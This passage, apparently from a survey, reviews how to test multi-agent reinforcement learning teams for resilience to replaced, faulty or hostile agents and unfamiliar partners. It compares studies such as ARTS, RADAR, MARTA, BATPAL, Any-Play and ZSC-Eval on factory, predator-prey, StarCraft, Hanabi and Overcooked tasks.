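The main argument for a shared test set is fairness. Every system meets the same agents, so a difference in scores cannot come from one system having been given an easier set. Chance can still affect the scores, and so can the choice of test agents, which may suit one system's habits better than another's. For example, test agents that pass on the right favor a system that has learned to do the same.

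A shared set also saves training. Phan and colleagues compared five main learning methods with 20 training runs each, which gives 100 systems in each environment. Training separate antagonists against each system at three ratios would take 300 more runs. The shared set needed only 40, ten for the cooperative agents and 30 for the antagonists. Adding a sixth method would take another 60 runs with separate antagonists, but the shared set would need no new test agents.

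Developers of conventional software are used to running the same tests on every version. Phan and colleagues note that testing typically takes half of a software project's development costs, and that learning systems still lack comparable tools. With a shared test set, a company that updates its robots every month could run the same test agents each time and see whether the update made the fleet less resilient.

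The test agents exist before training starts, so developers can also use them during training to check whether resilience is improving along with the ordinary score. If developers instead rely on an adversary trained against the finished system, they discover a lag in resilience only at the end, when they may have to repeat the whole training run.

Phan and colleagues ran each test case 50 times after every ten training episodes, so the 40 cases in the cooperation and failure sets required 2,000 test episodes each time. Over a training run of 40,000 episodes, this comes to 8 million test episodes, or 200 for every training episode. Test episodes take less computation because the agents don't learn during them, but few developers of large systems could run so many. Testing after every 1,000 training episodes would still give 40 measurements over the run and reduce the total to 80,000 test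 episodes.

Frequent testing carries another risk. A developer who saves the version with the highest worst-case score has used the test agents to choose the system, even though the system never trained with them, so the score will tend to be too high. Phan and colleagues ask for test agents that the system has ideally not met in training. It would also be sensible to keep some test agents back until the developer has chosen the final version.

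Passing the test does not prove that a system is safe. In 2020, Phan and colleagues wrote that ARTS "cannot be used for verification", because a system may have flaws that the test does not find. They would call a system that passes a variety of test sets resilient, but not correct. Apart from sampling error, the lowest score over 40 cases is only an upper limit on the lowest score over all possible newcomers, just as a trained adversary gives only an upper limit on the minimax value.

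This limit may be looser with a shared set than with an adversary trained against the system being tested. The shared antagonists learned to disrupt other teams, so they are likely to find weaknesses that many teams have in common, such as an entrance that is easy to block. They had no chance to learn that one particular team fails when a robot stops at the third crossing. A warehouse operator choosing between A and B can reasonably rely on the shared set to compare them. Once the operator has bought one, an intruder can study only that system, so the operator has good reason to pay for an adversary trained against it as well.

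## Does a high score with the training team predict how it copes with a partial change?

An operator could choose between two fleets without testing them with outsiders if the fleet with the higher best-case score usually coped better with changes too. To check this, researchers have trained many teams, replaced or disturbed some of the agents, and compared the results.

### A factory and a hunting game

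Phan and colleagues ran their first experiments in a simulated factory, where conveyor belts connect a five-by-five grid of machines. Each agent enters with a random list of four tasks, each for a particular type of machine. At every step, it can move to a neighbouring machine, join the queue at its current machine, or wait. A machine serves one agent per step. Two agents can share a place only at certain hubs, so the belts jam easily. An agent finishes when it has done all its tasks and reached the exit. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

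In 2021, they added a predator-prey game. The agents hunt on a square grid, with one randomly moving prey for every two hunters. A hunter catches a prey by stepping onto its square while a second hunter is in view, and the whole team gets a point.

### Near-perfect teams among antagonists

In the 2020 study, Phan and colleagues trained teams of four and eight factory agents. Some learned with QMIX and others independently, with each agent treating the rest as part of its surroundings. Each training run kept the antagonist ratio fixed at 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and each setting had 50 runs of 5,000 episodes. For each test, they drew 50 pairs of a trained team and a group of test agents and ran every pair for 100 episodes. They recorded the completion rate, the share of the tested agents that finished.

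Four agents trained with QMIX and no antagonists reached a completion rate close to 1 in training. But when antagonists took three quarters of the places or more, no setting trained without antagonists averaged above 0.5. Agents trained at an antagonist ratio of 3/4 held up well in the same tests, so a better result was possible, although that many antagonists would hurt any team in a narrow factory. The drop was smaller when antagonists took half the places or fewer, with every QMIX setting staying above 0.5.

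A very low best-case score is more informative than a high one, because an agent that can't find its machines with cooperative teammates won't find them with antagonists either. When eight agents learned independently and without antagonists, none of them ever finished in training or in the tests.

The 2021 study compared RADAR, which varies the number of antagonists during training, with four other methods. Three were standard ways of training a team: independent learning, COMA, and an actor-critic version of QMIX. The fourth was M3DDPG, in which each agent learns as if all the others were hostile. Phan and colleagues trained each method 20 times in each of four settings, for 40,000 episodes each time, and tested them all on the same 40 cases.

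| Setting | Cooperation performance | Worst-case performance |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 hunters | standard methods slightly ahead of RADAR | RADAR and standard methods about level |
| Predator-prey, 8 hunters | standard methods slightly ahead of RADAR | RADAR best |
| Factory, 4 agents | standard methods slightly ahead of RADAR | RADAR best |
| Factory, 16 agents | RADAR best | RADAR best |

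M3DDPG came last in all eight comparisons. A version of RADAR that always trained a single protagonist among antagonists also did badly. It improved fastest at the start, but its results declined once the antagonists learned to stall the protagonist. Training only for the most extreme case therefore prepared agents poorly even for that case.

The table shows that doing well with cooperative strangers doesn't guarantee a good worst-case score. It provides less evidence about the best-case score, because the study's curves for intact teams cover only RADAR and its variants. RADAR may have had some advantage in the worst-case tests, since versions of RADAR produced all the antagonists.

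### Sixteen agents did worse than four

The standard methods' worst-case performance in the factory was especially poor with 16 agents compared with four, even though distributed systems are usually expected to be more resilient when they have more agents. RADAR's worst-case performance was better in the larger version of both the factory and the hunting game.

The factory is a hard test of the idea that larger teams are more resilient, because if an antagonist blocks an agent on its way to a machine, no other agent can do the blocked agent's tasks. Twelve unchanged agents therefore provide no more spare capacity than three, but create more traffic. In a warehouse where any robot can fetch any box, size might help the standard methods too. RADAR's results show that a larger team need not be more fragile, even when its agents are not interchangeable.

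### Differences too small to rank by

Even if a high score doesn't guarantee resilience, it could still help an operator rank systems. It is least likely to help when all the candidates do almost perfectly under normal conditions. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, compared five training methods in a StarCraft battle with five units a side. With every unit cooperating, the five teams won between 94 and 98 per cent of their battles. When an adversary that none of the teams had met in training took control of one unit, the win rates ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. A team trained with MAPPO fell from 96 per cent to 0, while the team with the lowest normal win rate still won 20 per cent.

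Testing five methods in one battle can show that the ranking sometimes fails, but not how often. Li and colleagues collected far more data. They used 18 tasks involving robot hands, swarms of small quadrotor aircraft, traffic lights and voltage control in a power grid. For each task, they trained teams with 34 variants of the training settings and five random seeds per variant, producing 3,060 trained systems. They measured each system in 27 ways: once undisturbed, once under each of 13 disturbances, and once while recovering from each of them, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

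Only some of these are tests of a partial change:

- Six disturbances affect a single agent. Three tamper with its observations and three with its actions, using random noise, a simple attack or a trained one.
- Six apply the same kinds of tampering to all agents at once, at half the strength.
- One changes the environment, for example the mass of an object.

A little over a fifth of the experiments (18,360) measure how a system performs while one agent is disturbed, but even these never replace the agent outright.

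For each disturbance, Li and colleagues calculated how closely the undisturbed score tracked the disturbed one. The link was strong under mild disturbances and weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. The coefficient of 0.85 that they report measures how closely the strength of the link follows the severity of the disturbance. It is easy to mistake for the strength of the link itself, which would suggest that best-case scores predict robustness very well. The corresponding figure for recovery is 0.76.

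The pattern held whether one agent or all agents were disturbed. For tampering with actions, it appeared only when MADDPG, one of the study's three training methods, was excluded. MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, which probably explains why its teams withstood disturbed actions better than their ordinary scores would predict.

So the best-case score is a reasonable guide to how a team copes when a robot's sensor is slightly off, but a much poorer one when somebody has taken over a robot. Phan's experiments with replaced agents fit the same pattern. The correlation may also be stronger in a large study than among the teams an operator would consider for a warehouse. The 34 variants include some extreme settings, such as a learning rate ten times the default, and a setting that ruins a team will ruin it in every test, which raises the correlation.

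The best-case score can also miss changes within a single training run. Li and colleagues observed that robustness and recovery often kept changing after the best-case score levelled off. Versions saved using all three measures were significantly better than the version at the end of training, which many researchers keep by default. A developer who watches only the best-case score would have no reason to prefer one version to another after it levels off.

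Good results in tests that slightly disturbed every agent did not reliably predict good results when a single agent was disturbed more strongly, either. Li and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness uncorrelated, but their statistical test supports only the weaker claim that the correlation between the two kinds is lower than the correlation within each. That is still enough reason to test one-agent changes separately.

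### When resilience has a price

If the best-case score doesn't reveal resilience, developers have to train for it deliberately, and they may lose some ordinary performance by doing so. In the aisle game, where exactly one of three robots must enter, they certainly do. Suppose an intruder may capture robot 2. Let E be the chance that the other two robots make the team succeed if robot 2 enters, and W the chance if it waits. The others can't be right in both cases, so E + W can't exceed 1. The intruder picks the smaller of the two, which is V(π). The intact team's score J(π) lies somewhere between them, because an uncaptured robot 2 also either enters or waits. It follows that

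J(π) + V(π) ≤ 1.

A team that succeeds every time has no protection, and each percentage point of guaranteed success lowers ordinary success by at least one point.

The trade-off almost disappears if the robots play many rounds and can see who entered. Robot 1 can always enter while the others wait, then switch to tossing a coin each round once robot 2 enters when it shouldn't. Over 50 rounds, the intact team succeeds every time. The intruder does the most damage by entering in the first round, which makes that round fail and leaves an average of 24.5 successes in the other 49. Robots that tossed a coin from the start would average 25 successes with or without an intruder. Compared with them, a team that watches first averages half a success fewer in the worst case and 25 more when it is intact.

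The observations of Phan's 2020 agents, by contrast, did not mark who was hostile. Agents trained at a ratio of 3/4 did worse when cooperative strangers took half the places. Phan and colleagues describe their behaviour as somewhat conservative, because antagonists try to block the protagonists' paths, which teaches the protagonists to avoid everybody. These tests paired the agents with strangers, so they don't show how much an intact team would lose. The same limitation applies to RADAR's small deficit in cooperation performance, which Phan and colleagues attribute to the training effort spent on antagonists.

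In a direct comparison in the 16-agent factory, RADAR had a higher completion rate than its own variant trained without antagonists, even when no antagonist took part in the test. This may be because fewer agents share the reward when antagonists take some of the places, so each can learn more easily what its own actions contribute. The 2020 results for eight independent learners fit this explanation. None finished when all eight learned together as protagonists, but agents trained by the same method at a ratio of 3/4 had completion rates above 0.6 in tests where at least half the agents were antagonists.

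Changes in training settings show a similar pattern. When Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, the ordinary score rose by 53 per cent on average, robustness by 35 per cent and recovery by 60 per cent. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they chose the settings using the same three measures. But the settings also improved all three measures for teams trained with ERNIE, a method designed for robustness that was not used in choosing them. Apparently many current teams are so far from the best achievable performance that they can improve on all three measures at once. A trade-off like the one in the aisle game becomes unavoidable only when no such improvements remain.

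### Training with fewer, better-placed faults

One way to avoid excess caution is to expose the agents only to faults that matter. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*, do this with a method called MARTA. During training, an extra learning agent, the switcher, decides at each step whether a team member should malfunction and which one. A second agent, the adversary, then controls the faulty member, which acts either at random or as harmfully as possible. The switcher receives

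−(r + c) in a step with a fault, and −r in a step without one,

where r is the team's reward and c is the price of causing a fault. Suppose a stalled robot costs the team six boxes at a busy crossing and half a box in an empty corner. If c equals one box, the switcher gains by stalling the robot at the crossing and loses by doing it in the corner. The other robots then learn to be careful at crossings without slowing down everywhere. A variant of the method gives the switcher a fixed budget of faults instead of a price.

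In a game where cars cross a junction, the switcher concentrated its faults at the intersections, entrances and exits. Teams trained with MARTA scored higher under faults than teams trained with the methods it builds on, by 3 to 45 per cent in six comparisons over three games. The largest gain was in a foraging game, where the average return rose from 0.65 to 0.94. Each method had only three training runs, and the standard deviation for the team trained without MARTA was 0.28, so much of this gain may reflect one or two failed runs.

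These results don't show whether MARTA's caution makes teams perform worse when there are no faults, because the main scores all come from episodes with faults. Mguni and colleagues also set c to 0 unless they state otherwise, although they argue that values near zero make teams overcautious. A later version of the paper, *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, adds StarCraft battles and a comparison with M3DDPG, which MARTA won, but again under faults.

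Training for faults can also fail to help when faults occur. In the foraging game, agents combine their strength to collect food, so one can partly stand in for another. With two agents, the MARTA team did worse than an ordinary QMIX team in a test with faults. It did better than the QMIX team only as the team grew. Mguni and colleagues explain that losing one of two agents halves the team's capacity, so better training can make little difference.

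### Teaching agents to recognise trouble

Kazari and Dán come closer to the robots that watch before they change their behaviour. Their method, BATPAL, starts from an ordinary trained team. If that team scores V_max when intact, V_min with the most damaging possible agent in one of its places, and V with some other misbehaving agent there, that agent's severity is

(V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min).

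If a fleet normally delivers 80 boxes an hour and would deliver 20 with the worst saboteur, a robot that lowers the total to 65 has a severity of 15/60, or 0.25. BATPAL divides the severity scale from 0 to 1 into four levels and trains an adversary for each. The new team learns alongside all four adversaries. It also learns to estimate, from what each agent has seen so far, whether a teammate is hostile and how severely, and each agent bases its actions partly on this estimate.

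The levels are meant to stop the team from treating every fault as the worst one. Kazari and Dán prove that when agents can see the full state, a team prepared for level k of K falls short of the best possible response by at most k/K of the range from V_min to V_max. In the example, a team prepared for the mildest of four levels would lose at most 15 deliveries an hour through its choice of response. For a team prepared only for the worst case, the same argument gives a limit of 60.

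The table shows performance with and without a hostile agent for ordinary MAPPO, BATPAL and EIR-MAPPO, an earlier method that estimates which teammate is hostile but trains only against the worst adversary. The last column is for a team trained against the adversary in the test. StarCraft scores are win rates, and the others are rewards rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Task | MAPPO: normal / one hostile | EIR-MAPPO: normal / one hostile | BATPAL: normal / one hostile | Trained for this adversary: one hostile |
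|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.59 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Covering targets, 3 agents | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.81 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, 5 units | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.75 |
| StarCraft, 10 units | 1.00 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.87 |

BATPAL's normal scores are at least as high as MAPPO's in all four tasks. The differences are too small to make it the better choice for normal use, but they show that resilience did not come with a large loss in normal score in these tasks. The five-unit battle also shows that four units can win most of the time, even with the fifth working against them. The earlier StarCraft experiment by Lin and colleagues did not show whether four units could win without the fifth.

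EIR-MAPPO's normal score of 0.59 in the foraging game is the clearest sign of excess caution, although the rescaling exaggerates the shortfall. The original rewards range from 0.40 to 0.74, so a score of 0.59 corresponds to a reward of about 0.60, roughly a fifth below the best team's.

When Kazari and Dán removed the estimate of which agents were hostile, the normal score in the target task fell from 1.00 to 0.81. In the five-unit battle, the normal score hardly changed, but the win rate against the hostile unit dropped from 72 to 33 per cent. Without the estimate, a team has to find one way of behaving that works with both friendly and hostile agents, and Phan's agents had to do much the same.

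Agents can also become more robust without training against adversaries. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) describes a training penalty that keeps agents from reacting too strongly to each other. The penalty improved robustness against the worst adversaries and maintained cooperative performance in StarCraft and robot swarm control.

An updated robot could still cause trouble for any of these teams. Kazari and Dán tested the intact team and the team with one hostile member, but not a team with a cooperative newcomer. If the newcomer passes on the left where the others pass on the right, a team that has learned to spot unusual behaviour might mistake it for a hostile member and avoid it. A team that has learned not to react much to others might fail to adjust. Either team could cooperate less well with the newcomer, even if it scored very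 well both intact and with a hostile member.

### Experiments that would settle the matter

Testing how well the best-case score predicts resilience would require a large pool of trained systems, such as the one Li and colleagues built, and a test in which outsiders completely replace some of the agents. An evaluator could put the same cooperative strangers and antagonists into every system for a task, replacing first one agent and then several, and compare the resulting ranking with the best-case ranking. The evaluator should repeat the comparison within the top tenth of systems, since an operator would choose from those. If the two rankings agreed there, the best-case score would be enough for most purchases. The results so far suggest that the rankings would agree for mild changes and diverge for severe ones.

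Testing whether resilience lowers a team's other scores requires a different experiment. Researchers would train teams with increasing exposure to faults, for example by raising the antagonist ratio or lowering MARTA's c in small steps, and give every team the same total training. They would then report three scores for each team: intact, with cooperative strangers, and in the worst case. If a resilient team matched the best ordinary team on the first two scores, that would show that resilience on that task doesn't require scoring below what ordinary training now reaches. Failure to find such a team would prove less, because a better training method might still produce one. To prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, researchers need tasks small enough to calculate the best possible scores, as in the aisle game. They also need two versions of each task, one in which the agents can watch their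 teammates before it matters and one in which they can't.

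## Which agents belong in the test set?

An evaluator must first choose which outsiders to add to every system. Cooperative outsiders can be similar to the agents that trained together or very different from them. For adversaries, the evaluator must decide whether a fixed set can replace an attacker trained against each system.

### Distance from the training team

The unfamiliar partner most similar to a warehouse robot is one from a second run of the same training program with a different random seed. A robot whose makers wrote their own version of the same algorithm probably differs more, and one trained with a different algorithm differs more still. People learn in an entirely different way. Testing also gets more expensive as partners become less similar. A new seed takes one more training run, while people have to be recruited and paid, and they never act exactly the same way twice.

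Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, measured the distance directly. Suppose an agent learned with one partner and now plays with a stranger. At each of the stranger's turns, one can ask what the old partner would have done. The similarity is

S = (turns on which both would choose the same action) / (all turns).

The experiment used 30 agents trained to play the card game Hanabi, ten with each of three methods: independent Q-learning (IQL), VDN and SAD. Each of the 900 possible pairings played 10,000 games. The correlation between the two agents' similarity and their score was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the method. The pairings include each agent with itself, where the similarity is 1, which probably raises the correlations a little.

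A partner's training method was only a rough guide to how much it differed from the agent it played with. VDN agents averaged 7.70 points with other VDN agents but 9.97 with agents trained by the other two methods. Ten agents trained from different seeds may include several near copies, so an evaluator could use the similarity measure to check that the test agents differ.

Yu and colleagues also made training partners with a chosen similarity to an existing partner by replacing a fifth of its actions with random ones. Training with these partners raised scores with unfamiliar partners for all three methods. A tester could do the same to produce partners with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 without extra training. But these would only be clumsy versions of the old partner, whereas a robot from another company may be skilful and follow different conventions.

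### Seeds and implementations

The zero-shot coordination problem assumes that designers agree on an algorithm and then write their own programs, but researchers nearly always test one program with several seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this shortcut gives the right answer for other-play, which discourages private conventions by relabelling the game during training.

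They used Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They wrote 22 implementations that differed in details such as the type of network, the number of layers, the starting weights and whether the learning rate fell over time. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies. They discarded the 11 implementations whose agents scored below 5 with their own training partners, and paired up agents from the other 11.

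| Partner | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| same implementation, another seed | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| another implementation | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference of 0.04 is well within the uncertainty. The experiment took up to nine hours of computing per policy, or up to 1,584 hours in total on a graphics card, so it helps that evaluators may not have to repeat it for every system. Discarding the weak implementations is also reasonable, since an operator would not install an update that fails on its own.

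The result supports using different seeds as a stand-in for different partners only when those partners use the same algorithm. All 11 implementations train with other-play, which discourages private conventions, and the experiment shows that changing the network or the learning rate does not remove this effect. Ordinary self-play does not discourage private conventions, so another seed of other-play cannot represent a partner trained by self-play.

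Separate teams' implementations of the same algorithm may differ more than these 22, which all came from one team. Hu and colleagues found that adding other-play to SAD greatly raised its Hanabi score with unfamiliar partners. When Yu and colleagues added other-play to their own SAD agents, the score fell from 14.12 to 11.35, and it fell for IQL and VDN too. Neither team paired its agents with the other's, so these figures don't measure cooperation between implementations. But the two teams got opposite effects from the same published method, which is a reason to repeat the Yokai experiment with programs written independently by separate teams. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other games, base learners and coordination methods.

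### Partners from other algorithms

In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) tested what happens when the agents' training algorithms differ. They collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine training methods and had every pair play 2,500 games, almost 41 million in all. The table shows five of the nine methods.

| Training method | Own training partner | Same method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
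| SAD with extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD with extra task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| SAD with extra task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint then means only what it literally reveals about the cards, so the agents can't develop a private code. Separate training runs produce nearly the same policy, and agents score as well with partners from other runs as with their own. When paired with agents trained by other methods, however, they had the lowest score of all nine methods.

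Adding other-play to the second method in the table raised its score with agents of the same kind by 4.4 points but left its score with other kinds unchanged. Across all nine methods, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few data points. Testing with other seeds would therefore have been a poor way to choose an agent to work with other kinds.

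Lucas and Allen's method, Any-Play, trains two agents together. One receives a secret number at the start of each game, and both earn a bonus if the other can guess it from how the first one plays. The first agent therefore develops many distinct styles of play, and its partner learns to cooperate with all of them. Only the partner is tested. It had the best score when paired with agents trained by other methods, though 14.2 points out of 25 is still far from good play.

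These averages depend on which agents are in the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen obtained from earlier studies, 92 build on VDN, and 74 of those also build on SAD. Only five use off-belief learning. A different mix could change the ranking. Lucas and Allen warn that scores from different pools are not comparable, and that a pool full of methods designed to play with unfamiliar partners could favour such methods. As a check, they recalculated the scores with only IQL, VDN and plain SAD partners, none of which was designed for unfamiliar partners. Any-Play still came first, with 7.4 points, and off-belief learning came last, with 1.0.

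### People and their stand-ins

Distance isn't a single scale, since off-belief learning does poorly with some other agents but well with partners that imitate human players. In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* by Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), it came first among the methods entered for the two-player game, averaging 21.04 points with these human-like partners, compared with 13.91 for other-play and 10.16 for ordinary self-play. People's hints probably rely more on what the cards literally show than agents' self-play codes do. A good result with people therefore doesn't imply a good result with another company's robots, or the reverse, so a warehouse that has both needs both tests.

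The human-like partners, called human proxies, first learned to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site. After imitation alone, they lost all their lives in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games. They then trained by playing with copies of themselves, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated behaviour, and afterwards lost all their lives in fewer than 1 per cent of games. The two-player proxies still predicted a person's exact next move 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the pure imitators.

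Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies in live games with people. The proxies also represent a particular community, since all the recorded players followed a shared collection of strategies. In the publicly released sample of games, nobody scored below 13. Beginners would play quite differently. Similarly, proxies that learned only from a warehouse's most experienced staff would be a poor guide to how the robots cope with a new employee.

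Other-play's result also shows that games with a human-like partner can split between high scores and zeros. Its average was 13.91 but its median was 19, because the agents usually cooperated well but sometimes made three mistakes, which reduces the score to 0.

### Generating partners on purpose

Testing with people is expensive, and proxies need a large record of human behaviour, which a new warehouse doesn't have. Several researchers therefore train varied partners instead. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu and colleagues (2021) trained a population of agents, rewarding them for behaving differently from one another, and then trained one agent to cooperate with all of them. These differences can be superficial, such as taking another route to the same shelf.

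Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, start from what a partner might want instead. Their procedure for building a test set is as follows:

1. List events that can happen in the task. In a warehouse, these could include taking a box from the left-hand shelves or waiting at a crossing.
2. Draw a random weight for a few of the events and add them to the ordinary reward. One partner might get a bonus for using the left-hand shelves and a penalty for waiting. It still earns the ordinary reward, which discourages sabotage.
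3. Train this partner together with a second agent that receives only the ordinary reward. The second agent learns approximately the best response to the partner's habits.
4. Repeat with new weights to get a large pool of partners and best responses.
5. Keep the partners whose best responses differ most, and add earlier, less skilled versions of them.

Selecting newcomers by the best response to them avoids redundant tests. Suppose one newcomer always parks by the door and another by the window, but the best response to either is to fetch the next box. Both newcomers test the same skill even though they behave differently.

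To compare best responses, Wang, Zhang and colleagues count how often each event occurs when an agent plays. This gives a list of numbers θᵢ for each best response. They put the products θᵢ · θⱼ into a matrix K and look for the subset of partners for which the determinant of K is largest. For two lists scaled to length 1, the determinant is

det K = 1 − c²,

where c is the overlap θ₁ · θ₂. It is 0 if the two best responses are identical, 0.19 if c = 0.9, and 1 if they have nothing in common.

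To check the result against people, they ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens by their scores with human players, and again by their scores with each of three kinds of test partner. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 |
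| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The self-play method is last in every ranking, which inflates the agreement. Without that method, the 0.10 in the bottom row becomes −0.80. With self-play test partners, the other four methods rank in almost the reverse of the order people gave them, and a developer who relied on those partners would have picked the method that people ranked fourth. The comparison covers only five methods and two kitchens, but it is fairly strong evidence against filling a test set with self-play agents just because they are easy to make.

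Tests with the toolkit also showed that current methods fell further short of the best possible score with expert partners than with moderate ones. A test set of half-trained newcomers would hide this weakness. The toolkit's main limitation is that a designer has to write the list of events by hand, so a partner's preferences cannot include a habit that nobody thought to list.

Newer work chooses the surroundings along with the partner. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes a training method that uses an agent's return to find challenging pairs of kitchen and partner. Agents trained this way did better than those trained with competing methods across five test kitchens. Methods that select pairs by regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible result, did worse than random selection. A test designer could use the same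 return-based search to find partners that are hard to work with only in particular places, such as a robot that causes trouble only in narrow aisles.

### Unfamiliar situations

An agent may score low with a stranger because the two follow incompatible conventions, or because the stranger has brought about a situation that the agent never met in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, separate these causes with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an even-numbered bulb for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always tell which animal it is without any prior agreement about which button Alice will press. Even so, agents trained by self-play failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons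 at random got a perfect score with everyone.

They then looked for the same problem in Overcooked. They trained ten agents in each kitchen, repeatedly recorded games between all of them, and saved every tenth state. In the modified training, each episode began from one of these saved states, but every agent still trained only with itself. The table shows average scores in the three kitchens where agents had trouble playing with partners they hadn't trained with.

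| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner / stranger | With saved states: own partner / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

The gap almost disappeared in one kitchen, and fell from 118 to 71 and from 104 to 44 in the other two. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests how well agents handle unfamiliar states and is unsuitable as a test of coordination. This is slightly too strong for the two kitchens where a large gap remained. The saved states came from games between the same ten agents that were later tested together, so the experiment doesn't measure how well any of them would play with an agent outside that group.

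The new version of the game makes agents depend on each other for information. In some kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe and has to communicate it, either by pressing a button that carries a penalty or through its actions. Training with saved states no longer solved the problem. In five of the six new kitchens, agents still scored at least 138 points lower with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones.

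Operators need to tell the causes apart because the remedies differ. If the six old robots stop because a newcomer left a box in an odd place, the operator can train them with boxes in odd places. If they stop because the newcomer signals differently, they need a way to learn its signals. The evaluator can check this without new test agents by removing the newcomer, leaving the box where it is, and letting the original eight robots carry on from there. If they also get stuck, the unfamiliar situation is enough to explain the failure.

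### Antagonists that have never met the system

Antagonists in a shared test set learned to disrupt other teams, so they are useful only if they can also disrupt the team being tested. The best evidence on whether they can comes from the 2020 factory experiments with ARTS, in which Phan and colleagues tested antagonists from five sources on six kinds of system. They drew both the antagonists and the systems at random from 50 training runs, so most antagonists faced systems they had not trained against.

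The flaw rate is 1 minus the share of tested agents that finished their tasks. With four agents, antagonists trained with QMixMax produced the highest flaw rate, 0.67. With eight agents, antagonists trained with independent deep Q-learning (DQN) at an antagonist ratio of 3/4 produced the highest, 0.71. Agents that acted at random were the weakest test in both cases and produced a flaw rate above 0.5 only with eight agents.

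These figures show that learned disruption transfers, but they are not probabilities of finding a flaw, because an agent may also fail when the factory is difficult. For example, the eight DQN agents trained without antagonists never finished. That system is one of the six in the average, so it adds 1/6, or about 0.17, to every eight-agent flaw rate whatever the antagonists do. Without it, the 0.71 becomes 0.65.

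The comparison with random agents isn't quite fair either, because the random agents took half the places in a system while the trained antagonists took three quarters or more. Some of the difference may come from the extra antagonists. A better test would give random and trained agents the same number of places and subtract the failures that occur when all the newcomers cooperate.

The ranking of the antagonists also changed with the number of agents in the factory, which is a reason to take test agents from several sources. QMixMax is a striking case because its protagonists performed poorly throughout and would have given nobody a reason to choose its antagonists. Phan and colleagues also found flaws harder to uncover in systems whose agents kept away from everyone, because their antagonists mostly work by blocking paths. A test set containing only blockers would give such a system a high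 score even if an intruder could stop it in another way, such as by luring its robots away from their work.

A fixed set of adversaries is therefore enough for comparing systems, but it can't rule out that a different adversary would do more damage. One attacker failed against a repaired KataGo but won again after more training, which shows how quickly a fixed adversary can become harmless while the weakness remains. Phan and colleagues did not train new adversaries against each finished system, so their results can't show how much more damage those could have done than the shared ones.

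### Home advantage

All the test agents in the 2021 study came from variants of RADAR, the study's own method. RADAR's protagonists had trained against antagonists produced in much the same way, so the failure tests may have resembled their training more than they resembled the training used in other methods.

Phan and colleagues found that RADAR did slightly worse than the standard methods in most of the cooperation tests. This is only weak evidence against the objection that the tests favored RADAR, because the cooperative test agents had trained without antagonists and may resemble the standard methods' agents at least as much as RADAR's own. The objection applies mainly to the antagonists, and so to RADAR's lead in worst-case performance.

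The earlier ARTS experiments are more reassuring, because systems trained against one method's antagonists at a ratio of 3/4 also held up well against antagonists from other methods. The benefits of training with antagonists therefore seem to extend beyond the kind used in training, at least in this factory. RADAR's lead over the standard methods could still shrink against antagonists from elsewhere.

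One can measure a home advantage by letting each method supply test agents for the other. Suppose the results for two methods are as follows (the figures are invented):

| System trained with | Test agents from A | Test agents from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.65 |

A leads B by 0.25 with A's test agents and trails by 0.15 with B's. If familiar test agents give both systems the same bonus h, and A's real lead is d, then d + h = 0.25 and d − h = −0.15, so d = 0.05 and h = 0.20. A is slightly better, but 0.20 of its 0.25 lead in the first column comes from familiar test agents.

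Home advantage can arise with cooperative partners too, which is why Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn against making training and test partners by the same process. One method they tested, HSP, may have had this advantage, because it trains agents with partners that have hidden preferences and their toolkit generates test partners in a similar way. In one kitchen, HSP ranked one place higher with the generated partners than with people, and in the other it ranked the same with both, so any advantage seems to have been small.

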